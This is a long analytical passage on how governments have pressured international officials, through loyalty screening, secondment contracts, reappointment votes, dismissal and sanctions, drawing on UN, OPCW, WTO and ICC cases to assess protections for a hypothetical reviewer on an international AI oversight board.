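Ozonoff won his case, *Ozonoff v. Berzak*, in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit in 1984. Judge Stephen Breyer held that the order violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The board could count "advocacy of revolution" or of sedition against an applicant, but the government may generally punish advocacy of violence only when it is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Anyone who wanted a WHO job would therefore have reason to avoid saying many lawful things.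 The government replied that the findings were only advisory and that the president has special authority in foreign affairs. Breyer answered that an organisation was unlikely to hire someone whose loyalty the State Department had questioned, and that the government had named no harm that screening doctors would prevent. His ruling covered only WHO applicants.

William Hinton, a Pennsylvania farmer who had written several books about China, then sued and got the whole order struck down. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) had hired him in 1980, 1981 and 1982 to advise on grasslands in Inner Mongolia, and the US government had cleared him each time. His next clearance took about twenty months. The FAO would not appoint him without it, so he went back to the project in 1983 as an employee of the Chinese government. The clearance arrived in April 1984, eight days after a conference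 with the judge in his lawsuit.

In *Hinton v. Devine* (1986), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the government argued that Americans in international organisations were "de facto" representatives of their country. It said an organisation that put an unscreened American on a multinational team might wrongly believe it was "fairly representing the interests of the United States". This contradicted the idea behind Article 100, that international officials should not represent their governments. Judge Troutman accepted that keeping spies out was an important aim, but found no part of the order precise enough to enforce. He also called the hearing procedure a "sham", because the government could send damaging information to an employer before the accused person could answer it.

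Troutman barred the government from advising any international organisation about the loyalty of Hinton "or any other United States citizen" (Roy, 1986, *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional*). The government appealed, then moved to drop its appeal. The ruling, which came 33 years after Truman signed the order, protected future applicants but did not help Svenchansky and the others whom Lie had dismissed.

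The National Archives' *Executive Order 10422* (1953) lists amendments up to 1978 but no revocation, so the order has apparently never been revoked, although the government cannot use it while the 1986 injunction stands. Neither court decided whether a president may screen international officials, and Troutman left the government free to design a narrower programme. Breyer found the government's interest weak partly because Ozonoff's work was "technical and scientific, not political". Weller's work is technical too, but she reads classified files, so her government could easily name a harm that screening might prevent. Both rulings rest on the American constitution rather than the UN Charter, so a Chinese reviewer could not rely on them.

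## Can a government control an official through contract, pay and reappointment?

American screening mostly affected who got a job at the UN. Governments can also influence serving officials without arresting or suing them, because no immunity obliges an organisation to renew a contract or a government to nominate someone again. According to the United Nations, the Secretary-General told the General Assembly in 1986 that interference in an official's contract might have the same result as arrest.

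### Officials on loan from the Soviet bloc

The Soviet Union and its allies relied on secondment. The government proposed a candidate, the UN gave that person a fixed-term contract of up to five years, and the home ministry held a job open for them. When the contract ended, the government either agreed to an extension or named a successor. The official's next post, promotion and pension depended on the ministry. Soviet defectors and American officials reported that Soviet staff had to hand over part of their UN salaries to their government.

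In the mid-1970s, only one Soviet citizen had a permanent appointment at the UN, according to Theodor Meron's *Staff of the United Nations Secretariat* (1976). Meron also found that the UN apparently did not seriously consider Eastern Europeans living abroad who applied without going through their governments. By contrast, only 18 US nationals in the secretariat were on secondment in December 1974.

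In 1974, in the case of a Czechoslovak official named Levcik, the UN's administrative tribunal set out how much say a government has when it seconds, or lends, an official to the UN. In a genuine secondment, the government, the UN and the official have all agreed to written terms, and the official has a right to return to the old job. The Secretary-General must then take the government's decision into account. Without such an agreement, he may not use a government's decision to justify his own.

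The UN extended Levcik's contract by a few months against Czechoslovakia's wishes. Its personnel director then assured the Czechoslovak mission that the extension was exceptional and that "close consultation" with the country's authorities remained the rule.

### Rosescu and the nuclear agency

The IAEA did not extend the contract of a Romanian official named Rosescu after Romania objected to an extension. He complained to the ILO's tribunal, which also hears the IAEA's staff disputes, and won in 1980. *In re Rosescu and the Independence of the International Civil Service* (Meron, 1981) is a note on the case.

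When a Soviet official later relied on similar arguments, the UN's tribunal held that his case differed from Rosescu's. It found no evidence that the Secretary-General had sought instructions from a state or put its wishes above the UN's interests. The head of an organisation may therefore listen to a government's objection, but must still decide what the organisation needs. It is hard for an official to prove that the head deferred to the government instead.

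### Yakimetz breaks with Moscow

Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official, joined the UN's Russian translation service in December 1977 on a five-year contract, after the Soviet mission recommended him. He later moved to a planning office. In December 1982 the UN extended his contract for one year, and he accepted a condition stating that he was on secondment from the Soviet government.

Early in 1983 the Soviet authorities were considering replacing Yakimetz with someone they had already chosen. They wanted him to train this successor and suggested that he go to Moscow, but the UN refused him leave. On 9 February he applied for asylum in the United States. The next day he resigned from the Soviet foreign ministry and told the Secretary-General that he wished to keep working for the UN.

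The UN put him on special leave with full pay from 1 March and soon barred him from its buildings, but it promoted him that June. His head of office praised his work and intended to recommend a further extension, but in November the Secretary-General's office told the personnel department to let the contract lapse. His head of office called it "extraordinary" that nobody had consulted him.

The UN gave two explanations for this decision. In January 1984 Emilio de Olivares, a senior aide to the Secretary-General, told the *New York Times*, "We didn't extend it because we can't." He said an extension required Soviet consent, which the Soviets had refused. Before the tribunal, however, the Secretary-General conceded that he had been free to give Yakimetz another appointment. He argued that he had decided against it after weighing everything, including representations from two governments that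 wanted different things.

The distinction mattered because the General Assembly had decided that anyone with five years of good service on fixed-term contracts should receive "every reasonable consideration" for a career post. A Secretary-General who believed he needed Soviet consent could hardly have given Yakimetz that consideration.

The tribunal rejected Yakimetz's claim in June 1984. It found that he had been on secondment and had no right to expect renewal. It also inferred from a letter the UN had sent him that the Secretary-General had considered him for a career post, and criticised the UN only for not telling him this clearly and in time. Arnold Kean, the dissenting member, thought the official who wrote the letter had wrongly assumed that Yakimetz could not be given a career post unless he had a right to renewal.

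A UN committee then asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. The Court's opinion, *Application for Review of Judgment No. 333* (1987), left the judgment standing, although three of the fourteen judges dissented. The Court could not retry the case and could consider only whether the tribunal had failed to use its powers or had misread the Charter. It noticed the "apparent inconsistency" between the Secretary-General's legal argument and his aides' public statements, but held that misjudging such evidence would not amount to misreading the Charter.

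In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel*, the American judge called the tribunal's reasoning obscure. His criticism seems fair, because the tribunal accepted the UN's word that it had considered Yakimetz properly without asking how or when it had done so, even though a senior aide had given the press a different account. If other tribunals did the same, the head of an organisation could obey a government and escape review by citing other considerations.

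The judgment did not make Yakimetz permanently ineligible. A UN spokesman said he could apply for any post, including his old one, and would receive every consideration. Yakimetz applied on 9 January 1984 and, by his account, never received an acknowledgement.

### Three Chinese reporters who wanted to stay

Rong Qiu, Kefu Zhou and Jiping Yao did better six years later. They were verbatim reporters who produced the Chinese written record of UN meetings. All three had trained on a UN course at the Beijing Institute of Foreign Languages, passed the UN's examination in 1984 and received five-year contracts marked "on secondment from the Government of China". It was unclear what jobs China had seconded them from, since Zhou had gone straight from university to the course and Yao's last employer was an agricultural college in Shanghai.

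In spring 1989 their department recommended them for probationary appointments, the usual first step to a career post. In August the UN instead asked China to extend their secondments by two years. China agreed to extend them only until 31 December and said it would propose successors. By then the Chinese government had crushed the student demonstrations in Beijing. Qiu and Yao told the UN that they had joined protests against the crackdown, and all three feared what would happen if they had to go home.

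The applicants believed that China had singled them out because they refused to hand over their UN salaries. China had agreed to longer extensions for three colleagues who had joined at the same time. In the months when the UN was considering the applicants' requests, Chinese diplomats telephoned its director of staff administration and approached him in conference rooms to tell him that Chinese language staff should continue to rotate. Nobody kept a record of these conversations.

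The UN refused them career posts in December and let their contracts end on 31 January 1990. It argued that Chinese delegates had to trust the people who recorded their speeches, and that political hostility among colleagues would disrupt the service. It also warned that abandoning rotation could endanger the training course in Beijing, which supplied the UN's Chinese-language staff.

The United Nations Administrative Tribunal's *Judgement No. 482* rejected each argument in May 1990. Nobody had complained about the reporters' work or accused them of hostility towards colleagues, so the UN was punishing them for misconduct it only imagined they might commit. There was no evidence that China had threatened to close the course. The three were not on genuine secondment either, because the UN could produce no agreement setting out their jobs at home or their right to return to them. It was therefore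 incompatible with Article 100 for the Secretary-General to ask for China's consent or act on its refusal.

The tribunal ordered the UN to give career appointments to all three from 1 February 1990. As in the American cases of 1953, the Secretary-General could pay compensation instead. The tribunal set this at three years' net base salary each, a year more than its normal maximum. *Qiu v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (Knox, 1991) records that this time the UN gave them the appointments.

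The judgment could have applied to many other people. Knox notes that the UN usually recorded secondment with a remark on the letter of appointment, and drew up detailed agreements only when it lent staff to other organisations. But a government could get around the judgment by giving a reviewer a real job to return to and putting the terms in writing. The organisation would then have to take the government's views on renewal into account again.

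### Money from the official and money to the official

The Chinese reporters also wanted the UN to refund the money they had paid to the Chinese mission. The tribunal did not rule on this claim because the reporters had raised it too late. By then the Secretary-General was examining both deductions from officials' pay and government payments on top of it.

Some governments took part of their nationals' salaries more openly, through exit taxes, work-permit fees or compulsory contributions to emergency relief. In the late 1980s the Secretary-General objected that such charges were "designed to invade the salaries of officials". The UN had to refund them to keep pay equal across nationalities, so its budget in effect subsidised the governments that imposed them. Refunds also protect only those officials who dare to report the payments.

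A government that takes a reviewer's salary makes her depend on her ministry for living expenses and tests whether she will obey, though this does not secure a particular decision. If Joan Weller secretly gave her government half her pay each month, she would already be breaking the spirit of her oath, and the ministry could threaten to reveal the payments.

Some richer governments did the opposite and supplemented their nationals' UN pay, because it was lower than what they could earn at home. UN staff rules forbid staff to accept any payment, gift or honour from a government, except for war service. In 1987 the UN's legal counsel advised that a staff member could not accept France's Légion d'honneur, even for earlier work for the French government, until after leaving the UN. The Secretary-General had no power to make an exception.

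Under American law, federal employees who transfer to an international organisation may receive the difference between their pay there and what their agency would have paid, but only after they leave the organisation and return to government service. Meron thought this delay was the scheme's one redeeming feature. The official receives no monthly supplement while making decisions, but still has to stay on good enough terms with the government to go back. Competition from companies would make the pay gap much larger for AI reviewers. It would be safer for the organisation to close that gap than for a ministry to do so.

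A government can also pay an official's whole salary. In the 1990s the UN's peacekeeping work grew faster than its budget, and governments lent it military officers and other specialists free of charge. Mostly rich countries could afford this, and developing countries objected that it gave rich countries extra posts and influence. In September 1997 the General Assembly limited the practice to urgent temporary needs and very specialised skills that the UN lacked. It told the Secretary-General to phase out the other loaned staff, nearly all of whom had left by early 1999.

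The exception for specialised skills would be a serious weakness in an AI body, because so few people can judge a frontier training run that almost every reviewer would qualify. The states that would gain most from the exception would also have the most experts to lend.

### Jennifer Hillman's second term

A reviewer who has a proper salary and works for no government can still need her own government's support for a second term. Jennifer Hillman, an American trade lawyer, was in this position on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose seven members heard appeals in trade disputes between states. Members served four-year terms and could be reappointed once. Hillman joined in December 2007, and in 2011 the United States declined to support her for a second term. Another American, Thomas Graham, joined the body that December.

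Trade journalists and legal scholars have reported that American officials thought she had not done enough to defend their positions, especially in disputes over duties on unfairly cheap or subsidised imports. The United States gave no formal explanation, so this reason is likely but unproven. Even if it is wrong, other members had reason to believe it, and such a belief can influence decisions.

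Hillman's case is closer to Weller's than the seconded officials' cases are, because Weller also sits on a board of seven and needs a nomination for her second term. Hillman's own government chose not to nominate her again, so unlike Yakimetz, she had no decision by her organisation that a tribunal might review. Akay also lost his post when his term ended, though the UN Secretary-General made that decision.

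Secret voting would help only partly. WTO rules kept individual members' opinions anonymous, but the names of the three members who heard each appeal were public, so a government that lost could blame its own national for failing to persuade the other two. With only seven reviewers, Weller's government could make a similar guess.

### Why organisations still borrow people

Secondment has advantages. In January 1984 Patricio Ruedas, the UN's head of administration, defended it in a letter to the *New York Times*. He pointed out that the UN looked for qualified people in every member state, that it had always both hired staff directly and borrowed them from governments, and that many governments besides the Soviet one lent staff. A government, or a training course it controls, may be the only ready source of some skills.

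Borrowed staff also bring recent knowledge. This matters more in AI than in translation, because AI training methods change within months, and a reviewer who left her laboratory ten years ago might miss a dangerous technique in an application. Their home countries also benefit when they return. In the Chinese reporters' case, the tribunal itself praised rotation for building a pool of experts who would help China work with the UN.

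An organisation can rotate its staff without giving governments control over who stays. The OPCW normally limits staff to seven years of service, whatever their governments think of them. The IAEA's founding statute requires it to keep its permanent staff to a minimum. An AI body could likewise hire people from companies, universities and laboratories for a fixed period and require them to resign from any government post first. Some good candidates would refuse to give up a secure job. The requirement still seems worthwhile for reviewers with a vote, and people on loan could still advise them on technical questions.

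### What different contract terms would change

Three contract provisions could weaken a home government's control over a reviewer: a permanent post, a single long, non-renewable term, and a rule that no government may recall her before her term ends.

| What the government does | Permanent post | Single long term | No right of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks renewal or renomination | Stops this | Stops this | No effect |
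| Calls the official home early | No effect if the official is on secondment | No effect if the official is on secondment | Stops this, if the organisation enforces the rule |
| Takes part of the salary or adds to it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Offers or withholds a later job | Weakens this, because the official need not leave | No effect | No effect |

A permanent post gives an official the best legal protection, as the tribunal's rulings on the American dismissals of 1952 showed. But a permanent AI reviewer's technical knowledge goes out of date, and a biased one is hard to replace.

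A single long term suits the work better than a renewable one. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights replaced its judges' renewable six-year terms with a single term of nine years. If Weller had a single term of seven or nine years, she would have no second nomination to lose, and a different government might well be in power by the time she left. She would still need a job afterwards, and the shorter her term and the fewer the possible employers, the more she would have to think about which of them her decisions might offend.

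The ban on recall matters mainly for reviewers on secondment, and a government may be able to avoid it lawfully. In 1987 the UN's legal counsel considered whether the host country of a UN regional commission could conscript a member of the commission's staff who was one of its nationals. The General Convention exempts officials from national service, but the commission's agreement with its host made an exception for that country's nationals. The counsel saw no apparent legal ground for objecting. A treaty for AI reviewers would have to rule out such exceptions.

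Keeping the contract in force is not enough either. The Soviet Union did not get Yakimetz back, and the UN paid him until his contract ended. But he spent the final ten months on leave, and for most of that time he could not enter the building. If an AI body treated Weller the same way, she would keep her salary and title, but the board would decide on the drug-discovery model without her.

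## Can a government remove or sanction the officials it dislikes?

Even if Joan Weller has a nine-year term, a good salary and no government job to return to, a government can still put pressure on her in ways her contract doesn't prevent. It can persuade the organisation's other members to vote her out, or it can freeze her bank accounts and forbid companies to serve her. The United States has used both methods against senior international officials from other countries. Its sanctions also threaten Americans who work with the sanctioned officials' institution.

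### The vote to dismiss José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first Director-General of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, in May 1997. Three years later the member states renewed his appointment by acclamation for a second term, ending on 12 May 2005. But on 28 February 2002 the American representative criticised his management and asked him to resign, according to the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* (2003).

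Bustani stayed, and on 21 March the United States put a no-confidence motion to the OPCW's Executive Council. Seventeen members voted for it, five voted against and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed the votes of two-thirds of all the Council's members, so abstentions had the same effect as votes against. The United States then called a special session of the Conference of the States Parties, where every member state has a seat. On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani with immediate effect, by 48 votes to seven with 43 abstentions. Abstentions did not count there, so the motion passed although fewer than half of the states at the session had voted for it.

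The American government accused Bustani of poor financial management, a lack of transparency, negligence and destroying staff morale. He answered these charges and argued that the real motive was political. Less than a year before the American invasion of Iraq, he had been trying to bring the country into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have opened it to his inspectors. He also alleged that the United States, a major funder, had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed.

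The Conference's decision cited only a "lack of confidence in the present Director-General" and none of the specific charges. The OPCW later said that some states already had doubts in 2000 and renewed his term only because nobody else was available. Bustani replied that they had a year to look for someone then, and that in 2002 they found his successor in two months.

### Compensation after the fact

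Bustani took his case to the ILO's tribunal in July 2002. The OPCW argued that a Director-General is not a staff member, that the Conference had taken a political decision, not an administrative one, and that Bustani had skipped the internal appeals procedure. The tribunal rejected all three arguments. It held that he was an international civil servant like the rest of the staff, because the same sentence of the chemical weapons treaty forbids both him and them to take instructions. Ending his appointment early was therefore an administrative decision, even if the reasons were political. He did not have to appeal internally, because the appeal would have gone to a body set up under his own authority, and his successor would have taken the final decision.

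The tribunal found that the Conference had dismissed Bustani at the "insistent request of the United States" and for extremely vague reasons. A fixed term helps protect the independence of an organisation's head, who would be exposed to political pressure if the members could end it whenever they liked. The tribunal accepted that grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after a proper hearing before an independent and impartial body, which Bustani never had. It did not rule on the Iraq dispute or the alleged funding threat, because it had already found enough to set the decision aside.

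Bustani had not asked for his job back. The tribunal awarded him his salary up to May 2005, less what the OPCW had paid him when he left, and 5,000 euros in costs. It added 50,000 euros for moral injury. He had claimed a million, which he meant to give to the OPCW's programme for developing countries. The judgment came almost fifteen months after the vote. By then the United States had the new Director-General it wanted, and the organisation as a whole had to pay for the unlawful dismissal.

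Later complainants have waited even longer. Kanth (2026) reported in *Trade* that in February 2026 the same tribunal ordered the WTO to compensate two deputy heads whose contracts its Director-General had ended soon after she took office in March 2021.

### Why lawyers dispute the judgment

A staff tribunal normally reviews what managers do to employees, but in the Bustani case it set aside a decision of the body in which all the member states sit. *Casenote*, an article on the judgment, points out that the head of an international organisation is an employee who also deals with governments and runs one of the organisation's main organs. On this view, choosing someone the members trust is a political matter that a labour court should leave to them. The tribunal dealt with the political side very briefly, by treating the vote as an ordinary dismissal.

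The tribunal's jurisdiction over Bustani's case is also open to doubt. When the OPCW accepted the tribunal's authority over staff disputes, it did not mention the Director-General. UNESCO had noticed the same gap in its own rules and closed it in 1999 with a clause in its Director-General's contract. The tribunal held that this omission by the OPCW did not exclude Bustani, but another court could reasonably have decided otherwise.

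Without the tribunal, though, no judge would have heard his case. The OPCW suggested he could have tried negotiation, mediation or arbitration, but a dismissed official has little to bargain with, and arbitration would have needed the OPCW's consent.

Member states do need some way to remove an official. Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), lost his post in 2026 over allegations of sexual misconduct, which he denies. The United States had already sanctioned him for his work, and a rule that no official may be removed while a government is attacking them would have prevented the ICC from acting on the allegations. The Bustani judgment offers a better test, which requires specific charges and an independent hearing. In Weller's case, her government would have to prove a specific charge against her before it asked other states for their votes.

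### The American sanctions on the ICC

The ICC, in The Hague, has 125 member states and tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. It can prosecute anyone for crimes committed on a member's territory, including citizens of states that never joined, such as the United States and Israel. On that basis it investigated American troops in Afghanistan and issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant.

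The United States first sanctioned ICC staff in 2020, when it listed the previous prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and members of her office (Laucci, 2025, *US Sanctions Against the ICC*). President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14203 on 6 February 2025, and the government has since sanctioned thirteen people under it, none of them American.

| Date | Officials the United States listed | Total |
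|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Karim Khan (United Kingdom), chief prosecutor | 1 |
| June 2025 | Four judges, including Beti Hohler (Slovenia) and Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza (Peru) | 5 |
| August 2025 | Judges Kimberly Prost (Canada) and Nicolas Guillou (France); deputy prosecutors Nazhat Shameem Khan (Fiji) and Mame Mandiaye Niang (Senegal) | 9 |
| December 2025 | Judges Gocha Lordkipanidze (Georgia) and Erdenebalsuren Damdin (Mongolia) | 11 |
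| August 2026 | Tomoko Akane (Japan), the ICC's president; Abdoulaye Seye (Senegal), senior trial lawyer | 13 |

By August 2026, the US sanctions list included nine of the ICC's 18 judges (Corder, 2026, *ICC slams US decision to sanction court's president, prosecution lawyer*).

The US government sanctioned several of these judges for particular decisions. *US presidency* (Roberts, 2025) reports that two of the four judges sanctioned in June 2025 had been involved in issuing the Israeli warrants, and the other two had approved the Afghanistan investigation in 2020. On a Monday in December, the appeals judges rejected Israel's attempt to end the Gaza investigation. That Thursday, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sanctioned two judges from the majority and explicitly tied the sanctions to their vote, according to The Express Tribune's *US sanctions two more ICC judges over Israel probe* (2025).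 An AI reviewer whose vote is public could also be sanctioned within days of a decision.

On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the ICC itself, with effect from 7 April 2027. *‘Piece by piece’* (Quell, 2026) reported that the measures will cut the court off from dollars, financial services and technology companies, and give American businesses six months to end their ties with it.

### What happens to a listed official

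The order freezes any property a listed person has in the United States, bars most dealings with them and bans them and their families from the country. Many of the worst effects happen outside the United States. According to Newsday, Khan's bank accounts were closed and Microsoft cancelled his ICC email address. Hohler, who lives in Europe, told European parliamentarians that she had lost her Apple, Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal accounts (JusticeInfo, *Life under sanctions*). *‘Financial death penalty’* (Asem, 2026) reports that three judges who sued in New York said they had lost access to their bank accounts and health insurance.

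European banks comply with American sanctions because they need dollars and American partners, and because they fear being penalised themselves. Many go further than the sanctions require. The Jerusalem Post reports that Ibáñez Carranza's Dutch bank abruptly cancelled her credit card, which she described to the Guardian as "over-compliance". A bank loses little by dropping one judge, so it has little reason to study how far the sanctions extend.

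After the ICC issued a warrant for President Vladimir Putin in 2023, Russia opened criminal cases against Khan and several judges and put them on its wanted list. Russia is also the only country besides the United States to have sanctioned Akane, according to Shelton (2026), in *US imposes new sanctions on ICC president, senior lawyer*. The accused officials can avoid arrest by staying out of Russia and countries friendly to it, but they can't as easily avoid the effects of US sanctions on dollar transactions.

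### Why immunity does not help

Immunity does not stop member states from voting to remove an official, because a vote is not legal process and, in any case, the immunity belongs to the organisation whose members are voting. In an asset freeze, the government gives orders to banks and companies, and the official goes to court only if she sues. Even personal immunity does not oblige a bank to keep her as a customer.

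The United States also never joined the ICC, so it has made no promise to the court's officials. Even a promise may not protect officials, since the United States did join the General Convention, which covers UN human rights experts, and still sanctioned one of them. In August 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026) and three other organisations filed a lawsuit over the sanctions on this expert and on the ICC's prosecutors and judges.

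### Americans who work with the ICC

Under the sanctions, an American who provides services to a listed official can face penalties at home, so American staff and advisers are under threat from their own government.

Matthew Smith, who runs the human rights group Fortify Rights, helps the ICC investigate mass murder and torture in Myanmar. The order made this work risky because the results go to Khan's office, even though the work has nothing to do with American troops or Israel. Smith and another advocate, Akila Radhakrishnan, sued. In July 2025 a federal court in Maine temporarily barred the government from punishing them for communicating with the ICC, and in September 2026 it refused to dismiss their case, according to the ACLU's *Court Denies Trump Administration’s Bid to Dismiss Case Challenging ICC Sanctions* (2026).

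Other Americans have also won in court. Judge Jesse Furman blocked sanctions against two American rights groups and cited a 2025 case brought by two law professors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge bars sanctions on human rights orgs for working with ICC*. In November 2026, Common Dreams' *'Landmark' Ruling Bars Trump From Punishing Americans Who Work With ICC* described a federal ruling that protects Americans who engage with the ICC. Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Federal Judge Permanently Bars Trump From Penalizing Groups Working With the ICC*, called the bar permanent.

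These plaintiffs relied on the First Amendment, as Ozonoff did in 1984. The amendment protects what Americans say to the ICC, but an American on the ICC's staff also manages evidence, prepares cases and draws a salary. It is unclear how far a free-speech ruling would cover these activities. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reported that from April 2027 the sanctions will punish individuals who provide services to the ICC.

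Foreign officials are in a weaker position. Three ICC judges were still suing in October to overturn their sanctions listings and the executive order, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

If Weller were American, her government could pressure her without sanctioning her by name. It could sanction the review body and make it an offence for Americans to work there. She would have to resign or risk prosecution, and the government could say it had never interfered with her vote.

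### Blocking laws, other banks and diplomacy

In September 2025 the ICC paid staff in advance in case sanctions on the whole institution cut off its banking, according to Dawn's *US weighs sanctions against entire ICC; staff paid in advance as precaution* (2025). The advance supports employees, but the money runs out within months.

Since 1996 the EU has had a blocking law that forbids European companies to obey the foreign sanctions named in its annex. In 2018 it extended the law to American sanctions on Iran, but many large European companies left Iran anyway because access to the American market was worth more to them. A bank deciding whether to keep a sanctioned judge's current account faces the same choice, and the account is worth far less to it than business in Iran was to those companies. A blocking law would probably work only if European fines were large enough for banks to fear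 them as much as American ones.

A bank that does little business with the United States looks safer. On 2 December 2026 Amnesty International's *EU* (2026) urged the ICC to apply immediately for an account at the European Central Bank (ECB), whose statute allows it to open accounts for international organisations. Central banks in the euro area have served other targets of American sanctions. Amnesty also proposed that a group of publicly owned banks with little American business serve the judges, staff and outside groups under sanctions. An ECB account would let the ICC collect contributions and pay salaries. It would not replace American software, and an AI review body would depend on American technology companies even more than the ICC does.

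Both ideas need support from governments that have their own reasons to be careful. The State Department has considered pressuring states that have American military protection, according to the Zoryan Institute. Van den Berg reported that several diplomats from member states said privately that the ICC's power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states could be "clarified".

On 7 December the member states unanimously created a contact group of up to eleven countries to seek an end to the sanctions. They have so far not adopted American demands to limit investigations of political and military leaders, and the group cannot make decisions for the member states, according to The Express Tribune's *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026). But the members are negotiating under a deadline that Washington set.

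### Did the sanctions change any decision?

The American demands were specific enough to compare with what the judges did. According to Middle East Eye's *Trump administration issued ultimatum to ICC*, in December 2025 the United States wanted the ICC to shelve its investigations of Israeli politicians and to amend its founding treaty so that it could not investigate Trump and senior members of his administration. The United States also objected to the investigation of American soldiers in Afghanistan.

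The ICC's judges did not give way on Israel. The United States had already sanctioned nine of the court's officials when the appeals judges upheld the warrants in December 2025, and the warrants were still in force in November 2026. Judges have said that sanctions will not influence their decisions, but this is weak evidence, since a judge who had given in would say the same. The vote is stronger evidence because the judges who cast it suffered for it.

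The Afghanistan record is more ambiguous. In March 2019 the American government threatened visa restrictions on ICC staff who investigated its troops, and in April it revoked Bensouda's visa. DW's *ICC rejects Afghanistan war crimes probe* reported that judges refused to authorise the investigation the same month, partly because states had cooperated little and would probably cooperate less. Judges authorised it in 2020, but Khan set the American part aside after he succeeded Bensouda, citing the difficulty of obtaining evidence.

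*ICC judges order Taliban case split from Afghanistan probe* (Asem, 2026) reported that judges told prosecutors in August 2026 to open a separate case on the Taliban, after the Trump administration had threatened to dismantle the ICC. The judges reasoned that the Taliban's conduct since 2021 was "materially different" from what the original investigation covered (Euronews, 2026). On 12 November, five weeks after the sanctions on the whole court, judges closed the part of the original investigation that could have reached Americans. They cited "significant limitations" on the prosecutors' ability to investigate and secure evidence but did not elaborate, according to *International Criminal Court limits Afghanistan investigation to Taliban crimes* (ABC News, 2026).

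The timing looks suspicious, and Washington wanted the outcome. But *Judges close part of ICC Afghanistan investigations* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the inquiry into Americans had been dormant since 2021 and that the judges also closed an investigation of a militia linked to Islamic State. The prosecutors, whose two deputy heads are under sanctions, appealed. The evidence cannot show whether the judges would have decided differently without the pressure.

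The judges' reasons in 2019 suggest that a government can also apply pressure by withholding evidence, which can make a case fail on its merits even before judges who are not afraid of it. Weller's government could do much the same by withholding documents her board needs to approve a rival's training run. She could then honestly vote against the run, as her government wanted.

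## Is an official who reports government pressure protected?

A telephone call from a ministry is private, unlike sanctions or a vote of no confidence, so nobody else can act on it unless the official who took the call reports it. Before reporting it, Joan Weller would want to know what could happen to her if she did. The UN has a detailed policy on protecting staff who report misconduct, but it deals with retaliation by managers, not by governments.

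### From report to remedy

Kofi Annan adopted the first version in 2005, after a scandal over the UN's oil-for-food programme in which staff who tried to expose wrongdoing found themselves silenced, according to the UNCAC Coalition (2017), a network of anti-corruption groups. Tribunal rulings then weakened the policy. António Guterres issued a stronger one in January 2017 and the current text, the United Nations' *Protection against retaliation for reporting misconduct* (2017), that November. It works as follows:

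1. A staff member reports misconduct to the official responsible or to the Office of Internal Oversight Services, the UN's internal investigators. If the investigators see a risk of retaliation, they alert the UN's Ethics Office, which can act before any harm occurs.
2. If the staff member believes that someone has punished or threatened her for the report, she asks the Ethics Office for protection.
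3. The Ethics Office checks whether the policy protects what she did, and whether there is a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence at first sight that her report contributed to the harm.
4. If there is, the investigators take over. Management must now show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report. Meanwhile, the Ethics Office can recommend interim measures to the Secretary-General to safeguard her interests.
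5. The Ethics Office reads the investigators' findings and decides whether retaliation took place. It recommends remedies to the head of the department and, if the response is unsatisfactory, to the Secretary-General, who decides.

Someone who fails at the third step can ask for a review by the alternate chair of the UN's Ethics Panel, which brings together the heads of several UN ethics offices. But the Ethics Office can only make recommendations. According to the United Nations' *UNDT/2023/121, Reilly* (2023), staff cannot challenge those recommendations in court, but they can challenge what management does or fails to do about them.

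The latest yearly figures are in the UN Ethics Office's *Activities of the Ethics Office* (2026).

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiries about retaliation | 128 | 139 | 184 | 219 | 284 |
| First reviews completed | 34 | 45 | 40 | 55 | 49 |
| Prima facie cases found | 3 | 11 | 3 | 12 | 10 |
| Retaliation confirmed after investigation | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Over five years, the office, which serves about 46,800 people, completed 223 first reviews, found a prima facie case in 39 and confirmed retaliation in 14. Most claims failed at the first review. In 2025 the office received 284 enquiries and found retaliation in five cases, but that gap overstates how many claims failed, because most enquiries were requests for advice. The five findings came from ten investigation reports that reached the office that year. The figures don't show whether the claims that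 failed at first review were weak or the test was too strict, or how many complaints, if any, involved a government.

### Why a ministry falls outside the policy

The policy defines retaliation as harm to a person's "employment or working conditions". If a department head moves Weller to a worse job because she complained, that qualifies. If her government cancels her passport or sends tax inspectors to her parents, the harm is outside her job, so the definition doesn't cover it. The Ethics Office can ask a department head to reverse a transfer, but it can't make a ministry return a passport. The burden of proof doesn't help her there either, because it falls only on the UN's management.

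The policy may not even protect her original report. In *Reilly v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2023), the UN Dispute Tribunal defined a whistleblower as someone who in good faith reports a breach of the organisation's own regulations and rules. A ministry official who telephones Weller may be breaking her state's promise under Article 100, but staff rules do not bind that official. The January 2017 reform extended protection to people who report wrongdoing by contractors, non-UN peacekeepers "and others", according to UN News' *Secretary-General Guterres approves updated UN whistleblower protection policy* (2017). "Others" may include foreign ministries, but Weller should be able to find that out before she decides to speak.

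The policy would be more useful when a government applies pressure through the organisation, as the United States did with Trygve Lie. Suppose Weller reports a colleague for taking instructions from a ministry, the ministry complains, and the Director-General removes Weller from the board. Under rules like the UN's, the Director-General would have to justify that decision, no matter who had asked for it. The protection is worth having because much of the pressure in the historical record came through the organisation.

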